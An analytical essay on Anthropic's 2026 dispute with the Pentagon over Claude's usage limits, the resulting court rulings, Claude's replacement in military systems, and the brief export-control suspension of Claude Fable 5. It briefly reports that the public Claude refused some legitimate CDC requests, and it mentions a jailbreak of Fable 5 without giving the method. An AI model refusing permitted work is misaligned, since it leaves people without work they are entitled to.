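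According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. She writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. The Pentagon argued that private vendors shouldn't decide how it uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

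Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also objected on practical grounds that during an attack, a commander could hardly wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to either limit. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues similarly that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

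Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits. Lin found it undisputed that once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But before delivering a model, Anthropic could train it to refuse some tasks. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

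### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from contracts for sensitive military systems. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

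Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

It is doubtful whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without these limits. Wilful refusal of a valid order carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the penalties would have threatened executives more than the company. The government never carried out the threat, and no court has decided the question.

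Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. Lin later cited this as evidence that officials didn't expect Anthropic to sabotage its models.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave those that needed time to replace them, like the Pentagon, up to six months. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic.

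That ban could have let the government cut Anthropic off from its computing clusters without owning any of them. Amazon and Google, the main owners of the chips Anthropic used, both sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin found that the law Hegseth relied on gave him no authority to issue such an order.

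### Why two courts disagreed

In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
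| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Ruling still in effect | Anthropic waiting to hear if the full court will reconsider |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no good evidence that Anthropic would do that. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She had pointed out in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Michael's emails also hurt the government's case. On 4 March, two days after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing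 on a contract.

The appeals court read section 4713 more broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took the law's word "manipulate" to include simply controlling how a product works, whatever the supplier's reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in others, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

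Anthropic argues that under the majority's reading, almost any government contractor could count as a supply-chain risk. This worry seems fair, since most software makers build limits into their products.

The war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement, also affected the litigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a conflict.

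The two rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government. On 18 November the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court probably will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

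### How long it took to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the first week. The Pentagon planned to stop using it by about the end of August but took until about the beginning of October, a little over seven months after Trump's order. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that all use had ended, as reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

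The Pentagon needed longer because Claude was part of its main platform for organising intelligence, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors. In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The BBC's sources said that in late September staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and to support operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems aren't "plug and play".

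A replacement may not have to take seven months, since the old models kept working and the Pentagon had good reason not to disrupt them in the middle of a war. But the new models may do the same work less well, and there is little public evidence of how well they do it. Any difference in quality may be small, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026).

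OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and two other rivals, Google and xAI, also signed agreements during the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very similar to the ones Anthropic lost its contract over. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got what it wanted from a competitor. If not, the Pentagon could accept such limits, and its quarrel with Anthropic was mainly about who had the final say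 or about the company's public criticism.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5 was its most powerful model, and Fable 5 was the same model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department put both under export controls.

The department was worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a company that CNN identified as Amazon had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic thought the flaw was less serious than the government did, but complied. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic took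 both models offline for everyone, probably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were American.

The department's legal argument for the controls is unclear. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says the department never explained them. It presumably relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind its chip licences, but it had previously advised that providing computing capacity over the internet isn't an export. Anthropic didn't challenge the controls in court, so no judge has decided whether providing access to a model over the internet is an export.

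On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The suspension had lasted 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described any technical changes, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or officials decided they could accept it. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, reportedly took over the talks from Amodei.

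No American law required a company to get approval before releasing a model, but Lutnick's department had used export controls to much the same effect. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners after the government merely asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

The government complained in February that Claude had too many restrictions and in June that Fable's were too easy to get around. These complaints came from different departments and don't strictly contradict each other, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits for itself, not for the public. But to satisfy both, a company would have to build models with fewer restrictions for the military and stronger ones for everyone else.

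### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon but didn't change the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's leverage was probably greatest in the first few weeks, before any replacement was ready. Trump seems to have recognised this, because he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out. But Anthropic had offered to help anyway, and it couldn't have switched off the models already on the Pentagon's systems. In this case it was a supplier rather than an operator, as distinguished earlier, so it could withhold only new models and support.

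Anthropic was also an operator, since it ran the service through which the public used Fable 5. The Commerce Department could therefore stop people from using the model by giving an order to one company, which wouldn't have worked with an open-weight model.

Emerson's theory explains the Pentagon's position fairly well. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic only until other companies could do the same job, and several were willing to do it. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused the same uses that Anthropic did, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, compel one of the companies or do without the best models.

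The $200 million contract mattered little to Anthropic, which raised $30 billion from investors in the month of the ultimatum. But Anthropic told the court that the government's measures together could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the contract's value. The government's leverage came mainly from its power to scare away Anthropic's other customers, more than a hundred of which had contacted the company with worries about the ban.

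The courts took away much of that leverage, and a company can survive losing one large customer if the state can't stop it from selling to others. By October Anthropic had agreed to a new discount deal covering all three branches of the federal government, and it said that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Nobody has independently checked that figure.

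Anthropic might not survive losing its clusters, but it kept its rented chips throughout both disputes. From early 2027, however, either Anthropic or SpaceX, which has its own military contracts, can cancel their rental agreements with 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX could therefore take away part of Anthropic's compute in less than half the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

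### If there had been only one operator

If Anthropic had been the only organisation allowed to train large models, the Pentagon could have kept using the copies of Claude it already had, but no other company could have offered a newer model. To replace Claude, the government would have had to build a new laboratory or take over Anthropic, and either way it would have needed many of the company's engineers.

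If Anthropic had held a monopoly on new models, designating it a supply-chain risk would have been nearly useless, because the Pentagon would have been cut off from all of them. The government would have been left with Hegseth's other threat, which was to compel the company. A monopoly therefore makes a refusal more powerful but also gives the state a stronger reason to force the operator to obey. If the government held half of the operator's shares, as Senator Sanders has proposed for every large AI company, it might not need threats, since its directors could push to drop the limits.

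A monopoly operator would also be more vulnerable than Anthropic was. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because it had many others and did not need permission to train its next model. A monopoly operator would depend on a licence or public funding to stay in business. If the same government granted the licence and bought the models, the operator would risk its whole business each time it refused a request.

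Having a single operator would also make it harder to suspend a dangerous model. While Fable 5 was offline, its users could turn to OpenAI or Google. With only one operator, they would have had only its older models, or nothing if those had the same weakness. Officials would know that a suspension could interrupt hospitals, banks and their own departments, so they might tolerate a flaw that they would have acted on in June 2026.

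A state-owned operator would probably have less protection in court as well. Anthropic won in California because it was a private company that the government had punished for its speech. As Lin notes in her order, the government has more freedom to restrict what its own employees say than what the public says. An engineer at a state laboratory who publicly made Amodei's objections might lose his job and would have a much weaker case for getting it back.
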